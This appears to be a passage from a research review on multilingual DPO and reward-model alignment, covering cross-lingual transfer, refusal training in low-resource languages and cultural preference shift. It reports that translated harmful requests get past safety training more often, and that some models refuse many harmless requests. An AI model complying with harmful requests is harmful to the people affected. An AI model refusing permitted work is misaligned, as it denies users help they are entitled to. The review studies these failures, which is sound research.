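In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled comparison of English and target-language reward models for selecting DPO training pairs. They trained one reward model on 86,000 English preference pairs and others on machine translations of the same pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, picked the best and worst answers with either the English reward model or the one for the target language,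 and trained Qwen on the resulting pairs with DPO.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, labels from the English reward model led to better answers in Spanish, Italian and Korean than labels from reward models trained on translated preferences, and to equally good answers in Chinese. The largest gain over the original Qwen model was in Spanish, where the win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose by 9.3 points. Developers who have only English preferences may therefore do better to use them directly than to translate them. Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, though the difference they found was small. Neither comparison shows that English preferences are better than preferences collected from native speakers, because Hong and colleagues compared them with translations.

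The English reward models' advantage also varied by task. In Chinese, they were 17 to 27 points more accurate than the Chinese reward models on reasoning, but 11 to 14 points less accurate on chat. A developer building a Chinese chatbot might care more about the chat result.

### Labelling with the model's own implicit reward

Lin and colleagues used a model's own implicit reward to label new English answers. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did the same for answers in other languages, using a version of Llama 3 8B trained by DPO on English preference pairs. This is a demanding test, because implicit rewards had performed worse than explicit ones on unfamiliar wording even within English.

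The model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. To score a Spanish answer $y$, the researchers replaced the Spanish prompt with its English original, $x_{\text{en}}$, plus an instruction to answer in Spanish. The score was

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{en}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_{\text{en}})}-\alpha|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for it. The highest and lowest scorers became a preference pair with the original Spanish prompt. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs, using the DPO loss plus a term that makes the chosen answer more likely, and repeated the whole procedure once.

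Using the English prompt made the labels more accurate. Averaged over the four other languages, the labels agreed with GPT-4o 65% of the time with English prompts and 56% with prompts in the answer's own language. Translating the answers into English before scoring them gave 47% agreement, no better than guessing. An explicit reward model trained on human preferences in several languages agreed with GPT-4o 62% of the time.

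The next table follows the model through training. It gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, in per cent, after a correction for length.

| Stage | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.0 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| DPO on English pairs | 17.2 | 11.3 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| First round of self-labelled pairs | 20.5 | 14.5 | 16.0 | 14.5 | 17.1 |
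| Second round | 21.2 | 16.9 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.1 |

DPO on English pairs alone raised the average win rate in the other four languages by 6.3 points. This is much clearer zero-shot transfer than the two-point lead that Dang and colleagues found. The difference may be because this version of Llama 3 began with much lower win rates outside English than Aya 23, so it had more room to improve.

The two rounds of self-labelling added another 6.5 points. They required pairs in each language, but the labels came originally from English preferences.

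Results in lower-resource languages were uneven. After two rounds, the win rate rose from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai and from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. These figures are not corrected for length. In the main experiment, uncorrected win rates rose about twice as much as corrected ones, so the true improvement in Swahili may be very small.

### How accurate are reward models outside English?

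*M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) measured labelling accuracy directly by translating pairs from an English benchmark into 23 languages and testing about two dozen models on them. Models that write out a judgement in words lost 3% accuracy on average compared with English. Reward models that output only a score lost more than 8%, as did the implicit rewards of models trained with DPO. The implicit reward of Tülu 2 13B, for example, lost 20 points on chat but gained one on reasoning.

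Accuracy tended to be higher in languages with more available text. Average accuracy across all the models ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. Some of the loss came from the test's translation, since a better translation system raised accuracy by one to three points. The benchmark does not include Swahili.

Newer models score higher. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, trained reward models to reason about answers in 72 languages. The table compares their largest Qwen3-based model with several others on M-RewardBench.

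| Model | Training as a judge or reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the 2024 test | no specific training for the test | 83.5% |
| R3, 14B | English | 88.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | English | 88.2% |
| Qwen3, 14B | no specific training for the test | 88.5% |
| mR3, 14B | 72 languages | 89.2% |

The reward model used in *CroCo* is more accurate than any model in the original test, even though its preference data is only in English. Training in 72 languages raised Qwen3-14B's score by only 0.7 points, which suggests that most of the recent progress comes from better underlying language models. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports the best result yet among open-weight models, using an 8B judge trained to be less biased by the style of translated text.

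These scores measure how well a model applies English judgements to translated text. After Gureja and colleagues filtered and corrected the benchmark, native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with 94% to 98% of its labels. That supports the labels in those three languages, but the benchmark was not designed to find questions on which cultures disagree.

Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee better training. Anugraha and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on labels from either mR3 or Nemotron-Multilingual-49B, two reward models whose accuracy on M-RewardBench differs by less than 0.2 points. On open-ended prompts in 23 languages, Qwen's win rate against GPT-4.1-mini rose from 39.1% to 45.2% with mR3's labels and to 47.0% with Nemotron's. But on a knowledge test in 44 languages, its accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.8% with mR3's labels and only to 66.1% with Nemotron's.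 Both reward models had multilingual training, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse labels from an English-trained one would have been.

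## Refusing harmful requests in low-resource languages

To teach a model to refuse harmful requests, developers can use preference pairs in which the chosen answer refuses and the rejected answer complies. Chat models often refuse less reliably in languages with little text online. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models with 7B to 9B parameters. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but 43.9% in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

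Some newer models have almost closed this gap. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) translated 200 harmful English requests into up to 60 languages. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers (the attack success rate) and the percentage of similarly worded harmless requests that it refuses.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, translated | Harmless but refused |
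|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| OLMo 3.1, 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

OLMo 3.1 looks perfectly safe in English but answers about one in seven of the translated harmful requests. GPT-OSS is safe in both English and translation, but it refuses nearly a third of the harmless requests. The last column probably overstates how often the models refuse harmless requests, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. The translated versions also vary the details of the requests, so language isn't the only difference between the first two columns.

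Averages over 60 languages can hide poor results in a few of them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that the safety gap persists. It also found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions.

All these models went through several stages of training, so we can't tell from their scores what preference training contributed. Measuring its contribution requires experiments in which researchers do the training themselves.

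### The reward gap between safe and unsafe answers

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, looked for a quantity inside the model that would track its safety in each language. For a harmful request $x$ with a safe answer $y_w$ and an unsafe answer $y_l$, they define the reward gap as

$$\mathrm{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. The gap compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers. A gap of 1.58 means that a typical token of the safe answer is about 4.9 times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one, since $e^{1.58} \approx 4.9$. With a gap of 0.05, it is only 1.05 times as probable.

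The researchers machine-translated 100 English examples into five languages and measured the gap and the attack success rate. Each cell in the table below gives the gap, then the attack success rate as a percentage.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.58 / 9 | 0.36 / 22 | 0.60 / 15 | 0.29 / 50 | 0.04 / 55 | 0.05 / 57 |
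| Gemma 2, 9B | 2.32 / 0 | 0.69 / 9 | 0.76 / 4 | 0.44 / 14 | 0.42 / 24 | 0.41 / 26 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.87 / 13 | 1.81 / 9 | 0.78 / 20 | 0.69 / 21 | 0.14 / 69 | 0.20 / 98 |

Within each model, languages with a larger gap generally have a lower attack success rate. With only 100 requests per language, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so Llama's results in Korean, Bengali and Swahili are hard to tell apart. However, the difference between English and Swahili is far too large to be due to chance.

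This gap differs from the one in DPO's loss, which adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer and compares them with a reference model's. When Zhao and colleagues calculated the gap from DPO's implicit reward, the pattern disappeared. For Llama 3.1, the gap was 27.0 in English and 29.8 in Swahili, even though the model's safety differed between the two languages.

They suggest three reasons. First, unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals, which distorts a sum over tokens. Second, the companies had not released the fine-tuned models that should serve as references, so the researchers had to use the pretrained ones. Third, the implicit reward measures how far training has shifted the model towards the safe answer, which does not directly reflect how likely the model is to write either answer. A large shift may still leave the unsafe answer likely if it was very likely to begin with.

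The length-normalised gap is a useful warning sign, but the correlation doesn't show that a small gap causes unsafe answers. A model that has seen little Swahili may predict all Swahili text poorly, including a machine-translated refusal, and this could both shrink the gap and make the model less safe.

### DPO on translated safety pairs

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether DPO could improve refusals in the weaker languages. They took 100 harmful English requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. For each request, the chosen answer was a refusal written by the model before training, and the rejected answer was an unsafe one from the dataset. They used Google Translate to translate the requests and answers into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, which gave 700 pairs in seven languages. The experiment therefore tests DPO with pairs in the target language, not zero-shot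 transfer.

The main test was MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated by hand. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. It includes MPO, the researchers' alternative to DPO, which they trained on the same pairs.

| Language | Llama 3.1, original | DPO | MPO | Gemma 2, original | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
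| Chinese | 20.3 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| Arabic | 16.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Korean | 52.4 | 15.9 | 4.8 | 14.6 | 10.8 | 7.0 |
| Bengali | 49.5 | 22.9 | 12.4 | 20.3 | 23.8 | 16.5 |
| Swahili | 37.8 | 37.1 | 10.8 | 14.6 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Average | 31.9 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 11.0 | 10.6 | 6.8 |

(The paper gives MPO's average for Llama as 6.0%, but its six figures average 5.5%.)

DPO more than halved Llama's average rate of harmful responses but made no detectable difference in Swahili, even though a seventh of the training pairs were in that language. DPO hardly changed Gemma 2, which had less room to improve, though MPO still improved it.

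DPO did better in Swahili on AdvBench-X, another translated set of harmful requests, where it reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama from 48.6% to 18.2%. Training on translated preference pairs can therefore help in a low-resource language, but how much it helps varies greatly with the requests.

These rates also overstate how often the models gave harmful help, because Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant answers as successful attacks. This matters most for Qwen2.5, whose rate in Swahili was 98.1% before DPO and 98.7% after. It scored only 2.4 out of 10 for following ordinary instructions in Swahili and often wrote text unrelated to the request, which would be useless to a user rather than dangerous.

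### Pulling each language's gap towards the English one

MPO, short for Multilingual reward gaP Optimization, sets a target for the gap in each language. It pairs every translated example with its English original and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}^{t}-\mathrm{RG}^{\text{en}}\big)^2\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|h^{\text{en}}-h^{\text{en}}_{\text{ref}}\big\|^2\Big]$$

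$\mathrm{RG}^{t}$ is the gap in the target language under the model being trained, and $\mathrm{RG}^{\text{en}}$ is the English gap under a frozen copy of the original model. Beta scales the target-language gap here and does not have the same role as in DPO. The second term keeps the model's internal representations of English prompts, $h^{\text{en}}$, close to their original values so that its English abilities don't deteriorate.

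The difference from DPO is clearest at the start of training, when DPO gives every pair the same weight, however safe the model already is in that language. MPO's weight is proportional to the distance from the English gap. With Llama's average gaps and a beta of 1, the value the researchers used for Llama, that distance starts at 1.58 − 0.05 = 1.53 in Swahili and 1.58 − 0.60 = 0.98 in Arabic. MPO therefore gives more weight to the weaker language and stops updating the model once the gap matches the English one. This may be why it did so much better in Swahili, though the researchers did not isolate this effect.

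MPO left general ability roughly unchanged. Llama's average score for following instructions in seven languages went from 5.17 to 5.25 out of 10. But MPO could not make up for a lack of basic competence, and Qwen2.5's attack success rate in Swahili stayed at 92.4%.

In one test, Zhao and colleagues replaced each pair's English gap with a fixed target of 1.58, the average English gap. The average attack success rate on MultiJail was 5.1%, about the same as with MPO, and the instruction-following score was 5.17. A fixed target of 0.1 raised the attack success rate to 56.9%, and using the Bengali gaps as targets raised it to 58.2%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that each pair's own English gap is a better target than a single number, but these results give that conclusion little support. Much of MPO's advantage seems to come from setting a high enough target in every language.

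MPO needs preference pairs in each target language, because $\mathrm{RG}^{t}$ requires both a safe and an unsafe answer in that language. Lemofouet and colleagues are therefore mistaken in describing MPO as a way to avoid needing such pairs. MPO does make better use of translated pairs than DPO does.

### Training refusals on English alone

An early test of English-only safety training found almost no transfer to low-resource languages. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on an English preference dataset, using reinforcement learning from human feedback rather than DPO. They excluded irrelevant answers and measured what share of the rest were harmful rather than refusals.

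This share fell from 86% to 60% in English and from an average of 75.3% to 70.3% in Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French. In Mongolian, Kamba, Igbo, Hausa and Urdu, it fell from 80.4% to 79.2%.

The reinforcement learning was not very effective even in English. Supervised fine-tuning alone worked better there, lowering the harmful share to 43%, but it too barely helped in the low-resource languages, where the harmful share averaged 79.6%. The low-resource figures are also imprecise, because only about a quarter of the model's answers in those languages were relevant enough to count.

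Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested transfer directly with DPO and found it much stronger. They covered 12 European languages and started from two versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered to refuse rarely. They trained each model on either 2,889 English pairs or 2,889 pairs in each of the 12 languages. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

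| Model and languages | Standard Llama 3.1 | Altered, before DPO | DPO, English pairs only | DPO, all 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, high-resource | 2.0 | 59.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 8B, lower-resource | 18.5 | 59.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 70B, high-resource | 1.6 | 67.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 70B, lower-resource | 4.4 | 68.7 | 9.1 | 0.8 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English pairs are not enough to ensure safety in other languages. This is right for the 70B model, which still answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. But their wording understates how strongly the English training transferred. The share of harmful requests answered fell from 68.7% to 9.1% without any pairs in the other languages. Training on all 12 languages did better in the 70B model, though it also used twelve times as many pairs.

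The 8B model's even lower rates may partly reflect a switch to English. After English-only training, it answered in the user's language much less often, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, and an English refusal to a Slovenian request counts as safe. The 70B model almost always replied in the user's language, so it is the better test of whether a model can refuse in Slovenian.

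English was also the best single source language for the 8B model. After training on English pairs, its attack success rate averaged 2.7% in the 11 other languages, compared with 22.0% after training on Latvian pairs alone. Even in Latvian, the rate was slightly lower after training on English pairs (6.2%) than after training on Latvian pairs (8.1%).

Two features of the experiment probably made transfer easier. Llama 3.1 had already learned to refuse in all these languages before other developers altered it, so the English pairs may have only restored that behaviour. The languages are also fairly well resourced by global standards. Aziz and colleagues, for example, classify Polish as high-resource based on its share of a large collection of web pages.

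Neither Shen and colleagues nor Krasnodębska and colleagues trained a model with DPO on English refusals and then tested it in a language such as Swahili or Igbo. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) offers a partial comparison, using a method that trains selected parts of a model. Training on high-resource languages alone gave worse results than training on other languages as well, especially in Qwen3-8B.

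### Why refusals may transfer less well than detoxification

The choice of languages explains part of the contrast with the success of English-only detoxification. Li and colleagues tested detoxification only in high- and medium-resource languages. Refusals also transferred well in the European languages that Krasnodębska and colleagues studied. Shen and colleagues found the clearest failure in languages that the detoxification study did not include.

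The two tasks also differ because a model can become less toxic by making abusive words less likely whatever the prompt, but whether it should refuse depends on the request. For example, it should explain how to store a pesticide safely but not how to poison someone with it. Perhaps models fail to refuse in Swahili because they don't recognise that a request is harmful.

Aziz and colleagues used activations from high-resource languages to build a score for how harmful a request is, then applied it to other languages. In most of the 23 languages, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time. The activations therefore contained information about harmfulness that the models often failed to use.

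Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, which suggests how a model can answer them even when their scores distinguish them from harmless ones. Suppose harmful English requests score about 8, harmless ones about 2, and the model refuses anything above 5. If harmful Swahili requests score about 4 and harmless ones about 0, the score still separates them perfectly, but the model answers both.

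Other evidence suggests a weaker connection between languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that prompts in low-resource languages are only weakly linked to the representations involved in English safety, although this evidence is correlational. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that the internal representations of refusal shared by safer languages are weaker in languages where the model already answers most harmful requests.

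Zhao and colleagues blame noisy translation for DPO's poor results. Evidence from outside safety training gives this explanation some support. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi experiment with supervised fine-tuning and DPO in which 40,000 translated samples selected for quality worked at least as well as 200,000 unselected ones.

But noise can't fully explain the Swahili result on MultiJail. MPO succeeded with the same translated pairs, and ORPO, a preference loss without a reference model, partly succeeded, reducing Llama's attack success rate in Swahili to 21.3%. Zhao and colleagues also tried pairs in which the model wrote its answers directly in each language and a translation model ranked them by how well they matched an English answer. Training on these pairs with DPO raised the Swahili rate to 42.9%, while training with MPO lowered it to 8.3%. The choice of loss evidently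 mattered more here than how the researchers made the pairs.

English-only training uses no translations, so noisy pairs can't explain its failure. Shen and colleagues attribute that failure to pretraining data that contains too little text in low-resource languages. In their experiments, training on preferences in Kamba, a language of Kenya, did not make the model safer in Kamba either. Their reward model, trained on translated preferences, was only 49.4% accurate in low-resource languages, no better than guessing.

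To test the explanation, they repeated supervised safety training on a version of Llama 2 that had received further multilingual pretraining. The share of harmful responses in low-resource languages was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% for the ordinary version. It fell by the same 2.4 points in high-resource languages, so the gap did not narrow. This small change in one model can't rule out the pretraining explanation, especially as Qwen2.5's irrelevant answers in Swahili show how little safety training can do when a model barely understands the language.

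## Dialects, local harms and differing preferences

Even if everything a model learned from English pairs carried over perfectly to Arabic, its answers could still be wrong for Arabic speakers because of preference shift, meaning that they might rank the same answers differently. Researchers can easily mistake this failure for success, since the model does exactly what it learned from its training pairs.

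### A good translation with the wrong label

Moral views can differ widely between countries. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) quotes survey results on whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. In the United States, 80% of respondents called it acceptable or not a moral issue and 16% called it unacceptable, compared with 14% and 86% in Jordan.

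Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to drink alcohol. Answer A is that drinking in moderation is a personal choice and not wrong. Answer B is that drinking is wrong and the user should avoid it. Assume that raters prefer the answer closer to their own view, and leave out those who replied that it depends. About 83% of American raters would then choose A, but only 14% of Jordanian raters would. In the Bradley-Terry model, A's score minus B's is the log of the odds that a rater chooses A:

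$$\text{United States: } \log\frac{0.80}{0.16}\approx 1.6 \qquad\qquad \text{Jordan: } \log\frac{0.14}{0.86}\approx -1.8$$

If developers translate the pair into flawless Arabic but keep the American label, with A chosen and B rejected, DPO will make A more likely relative to B, although about six in seven Jordanian raters would choose B. Better translation can't correct the label, even if it removes noise from the text. A model trained only on the English pair would learn the same wrong ranking if the preference transferred perfectly to Arabic, and a benchmark made by translating English pairs would count that ranking as correct.

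The example assumes that people want a chatbot to share their opinions. Some may prefer an answer that explains both views, which neither A nor B does.

### Effects on dialects, languages and opinions

Ryan and colleagues looked for unequal effects in finished models by comparing two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with seven models that developers had built from them. Three of the seven had only supervised fine-tuning. The other four also had preference training, using DPO for Tülu 2 and Zephyr and reinforcement learning for Llama 2 Chat and Starling.

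In the dialect test, a model read the transcript of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Nigerian or Indian English and had to guess the secret word. Before fine-tuning, Mistral guessed correctly about 8% of the time in each dialect. The table gives the gains from supervised fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Model after fine-tuning | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
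| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Accuracy improved in every dialect, but the gap between dialects grew from about one point to as much as 17.1 points. Preference training changed accuracy much less. DPO, which turned Mistral SFT into Zephyr, significantly improved accuracy only in American English. Most of the gap therefore arose before preference training. Some of it may also exist because the transcripts in some dialects were harder. The base models failed on nearly all the transcripts, so their scores could not have shown a difference in difficulty.

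Mostly English training affected other languages better than one might expect. Ryan and colleagues tested reading comprehension in Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. Tülu improved in all nine, and no model became significantly worse in any. In a harder test, which required copying the answer out of a passage, Tülu improved in six languages, while Zephyr became significantly worse in six. All four preference-trained models lost accuracy in Bengali on this test, from 0.8% (Starling) to 12.7% (Llama 2 Chat).

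The researchers trace these differences to the fine-tuning data. About 13% of Tülu's data was in languages other than English, mostly by accident, but only 71 of its roughly 1.3 million samples were in Bengali. Zephyr's data was 99.9% English. Tülu's gains are therefore weak evidence that English preferences transfer.

Ryan and colleagues compared models' answer probabilities on 245 opinion survey questions with the answers of people in seven countries. Agreement with Americans was 0.3 points higher than agreement with Jordanians for Llama 2, and 4.5 points higher for Llama 2 Chat. The lead over agreement with Chinese respondents grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. Agreement with Nigerians was 2.5 points higher than agreement with Americans for Llama 2, but 3.5 points lower for Llama 2 Chat. The other models showed similar trends, while agreement with Germans and Australians hardly changed relative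 to agreement with Americans. These comparisons cover all training after the base model, so they don't show how much DPO contributed.

A language model does not always pick up the bias of the reward model used to train it. The reward model used to train Starling ranked countries much as Americans did in a 2017 Gallup poll (correlation 0.93). But the Starling language model's ranking stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference training does not change a model's opinions on a subject if none of the training prompts are about that subject.

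### Global and local harms

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained a model with DPO on harms that native speakers had identified. They paid speakers of eight languages to write about 900 harmful prompts each and to label each harm as global or local. A request for bomb-making instructions is a global harm. The guidelines gave two examples of local harm. One was a question about the best way to consume marijuana, which is legal in some countries. The other was a mother calling her baby a "little monkey", which is affectionate in some languages but very offensive in Persian. Annotators often chose the wrong label. About a third of the final 7,419 prompts are local.

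To make preference pairs, the researchers took 50 global and 50 local prompts per language and had Command R+ write variations on them. Command R+ and the 35B version of Aya 23 answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. Native speakers decided which requests were harmful but didn't rank the answers. If GPT-4's choices don't match what a Filipino or Russian reader would find acceptable, the pairs contain the same kind of wrong label as the alcohol example.

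The researchers trained an early version of Aya 23 8B in six languages on a mix of these pairs and general ones, with safety pairs making up 15% of the total. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful. "Best answers" means supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, and "random answers" means fine-tuning on an answer picked at random from each pair.

| Language | Before | Best answers | Random answers | DPO only | Best answers, then DPO |
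|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.2 | 11.5 | 23.8 | 26.2 | 11.6 |
| Hindi | 26.9 | 14.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 | 15.5 |
| Arabic | 30.0 | 12.9 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 12.6 |
| French | 31.8 | 15.5 | 21.0 | 21.5 | 18.4 |
| Spanish | 33.5 | 15.6 | 22.9 | 24.4 | 15.1 |
| Russian | 28.5 | 12.0 | 20.7 | 21.0 | 12.0 |
| Average | 31.3 | 13.6 | 21.0 | 22.4 | 14.2 |

The averages match those the paper reports for English prompts translated into the other languages. On the prompts that native speakers wrote, fine-tuning followed by DPO reduced harmful answers by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi. In French the reduction was only 32.1%, and answers to local prompts became more harmful.

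Aakanksha and colleagues recommend fine-tuning followed by DPO, but the safety gain came from the fine-tuning. Adding DPO left the average rate of harmful answers slightly higher. The evidence for adding DPO comes from general requests, for which the researchers published only averages over the six languages. Against the original model, fine-tuning on the best answers won 67.4% of comparisons and lost 27.0%, and adding DPO changed this to 71.0% and 26.1%. The lead, wins minus losses, thus rose from 40.4 to 44.9 points, but with 200 prompts per language each lead has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the increase could be chance. DPO alone won 48.0% and lost 39.2%, and fine-tuning on random answers won 58.8% and lost 36.0%. After fine-tuning and DPO, the model's translation scores were more than 20% lower than the original model's.

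The researchers then trained models on only one kind of harm and tested them on both. The next table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning and DPO. The starting rates are calculated from the published reductions.

| Safety pairs in training | Local test prompts | Global test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | about 26 | about 36 |
| Global only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
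| Global and local | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training on either local or global harms greatly reduced the other kind. Even on global prompts, local pairs worked better than global pairs or a mixture of the two. It is hard to see why adding global pairs would make a model worse at refusing global harms, so the difference may come from the particular examples or from chance variation between training runs. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the advantage of local pairs was much smaller.

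This transfer does not mean that DPO overcame preference shift, because recognising many local harms requires local knowledge but not different preferences. For example, one of the local prompts asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, shouldn't be educated. Someone in Canada may not know who the Badjao are, but would probably object to the request after finding out. A general habit of refusing to demean people could cover such harms. The marijuana question is different, since the right answer depends on where the user lives.

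Native speakers also found far more harm than GPT-4 did. In a sample of answers, they judged 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 30.5% after fine-tuning and DPO. GPT-4's figures were 30.8% and 14.4%. The native speakers therefore saw a large improvement, but still considered nearly a third of the final model's answers harmful. GPT-4 may be worse at judging local harms than global ones, but the paper doesn't split the human judgements between the two.

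### Teaching cultural preferences directly

DPO could instead teach a model another culture's preferences. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would if asked in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The questions could have several correct answers. For example, the chess champion Boris Spassky held more than one citizenship, so a model may name a different country depending on the language of the question.

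Manev trained two sets of adapters, one on factual pairs and one on cultural pairs. In the factual pairs, the chosen answer was one the model preferred when asked in the target language, and the rejected answer was one it preferred when asked in English. The cultural pairs came from 50 everyday scenarios per language, written with the help of Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one scenario, the Spanish choice was to have dinner at 9:30 or 10 pm, and the English choice was 6:30 or 7 pm. The cultural pairs were meant to teach a general outlook and did not use the facts in the test.

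Manev compared the model's answers in English and the target language using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when the model gives each answer as often in one language as in the other. Manev used three versions of the factual pairs and the test, which differed in how much the English and target answers could overlap. The table gives distances for the version Manev considers most reliable. The persona prompt told the untrained model to answer as a typical person from the country.

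| Target | Before | Factual pairs | Cultural pairs | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.501 | 0.522 | 0.490 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.458 | 0.439 | 0.396 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.462 | 0.428 | 0.411 |

Cultural pairs about dinner times and recycling made the model's answers about citizenship and occupations more like those it gave in the target language. They reduced the distance from the target-language answers in all nine combinations of version and language, though the Spanish results were never statistically significant. Factual pairs reduced it further in six of the nine.

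Manev attributes the weaker gains to the cultural pairs' lack of specificity. This makes sense because the factual pairs directly train the kind of choice that the test measures. But Manev overstates the difference by calling the cultural gains "consistently weaker", since the table shows them ahead in German and Spanish. The cultural dataset also has only 50 scenarios per language, so a larger one might do better.

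Training on factual pairs did not transfer in the other direction. When Manev gave the cultural scenarios to the models trained on factual pairs, they picked the target culture's option 32.7% of the time, the same as the untrained model. The persona prompt raised this to 86.0%. Gemma evidently already had much of the relevant cultural knowledge, and a simple instruction drew it out better than DPO did. However, no German, Spanish or Bulgarian raters judged the answers, and some scenarios were deliberately stereotypical, so the results don't show that users in those countries would prefer those answers.

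### Preference pairs from native speakers

The dataset in *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, including social norms, proverbs and everyday customs. Nine models answered each question, and native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. The researchers then trained four models with DPO on the highest- and lowest-rated answers and compared the results with DPO on general preference data. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers from 1 to 10 against human references. The table gives the average change in score across the four models.

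| Preference pairs | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca, translated from English | +0.15 | −0.17 |
| UltraFeedback, translated from English | +0.34 | +0.08 |
| HelpSteer3, general questions with human labels | not tested | −0.25 |
| CARE, cultural questions with native labels | +0.45 | +0.48 |

The native CARE pairs did best on average, although translated UltraFeedback narrowly beat them for Llama 3.1 in Arabic. But this comparison doesn't isolate the value of native labels, because the CARE pairs also resemble the test questions. The HelpSteer3 result suggests that what the questions are about matters a great deal, since human labels on general Chinese questions lowered the average score. To separate the two effects, researchers could translate the CARE questions and answers into English, have Americans label them, and train on those labels.

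Native pairs also helped little when a model had limited knowledge of the culture. Mistral 7B gained only 0.08 points in Chinese and 0.01 in Japanese. DPO can train a model to choose the more suitable of two answers, but it is a poor way to teach it new facts.

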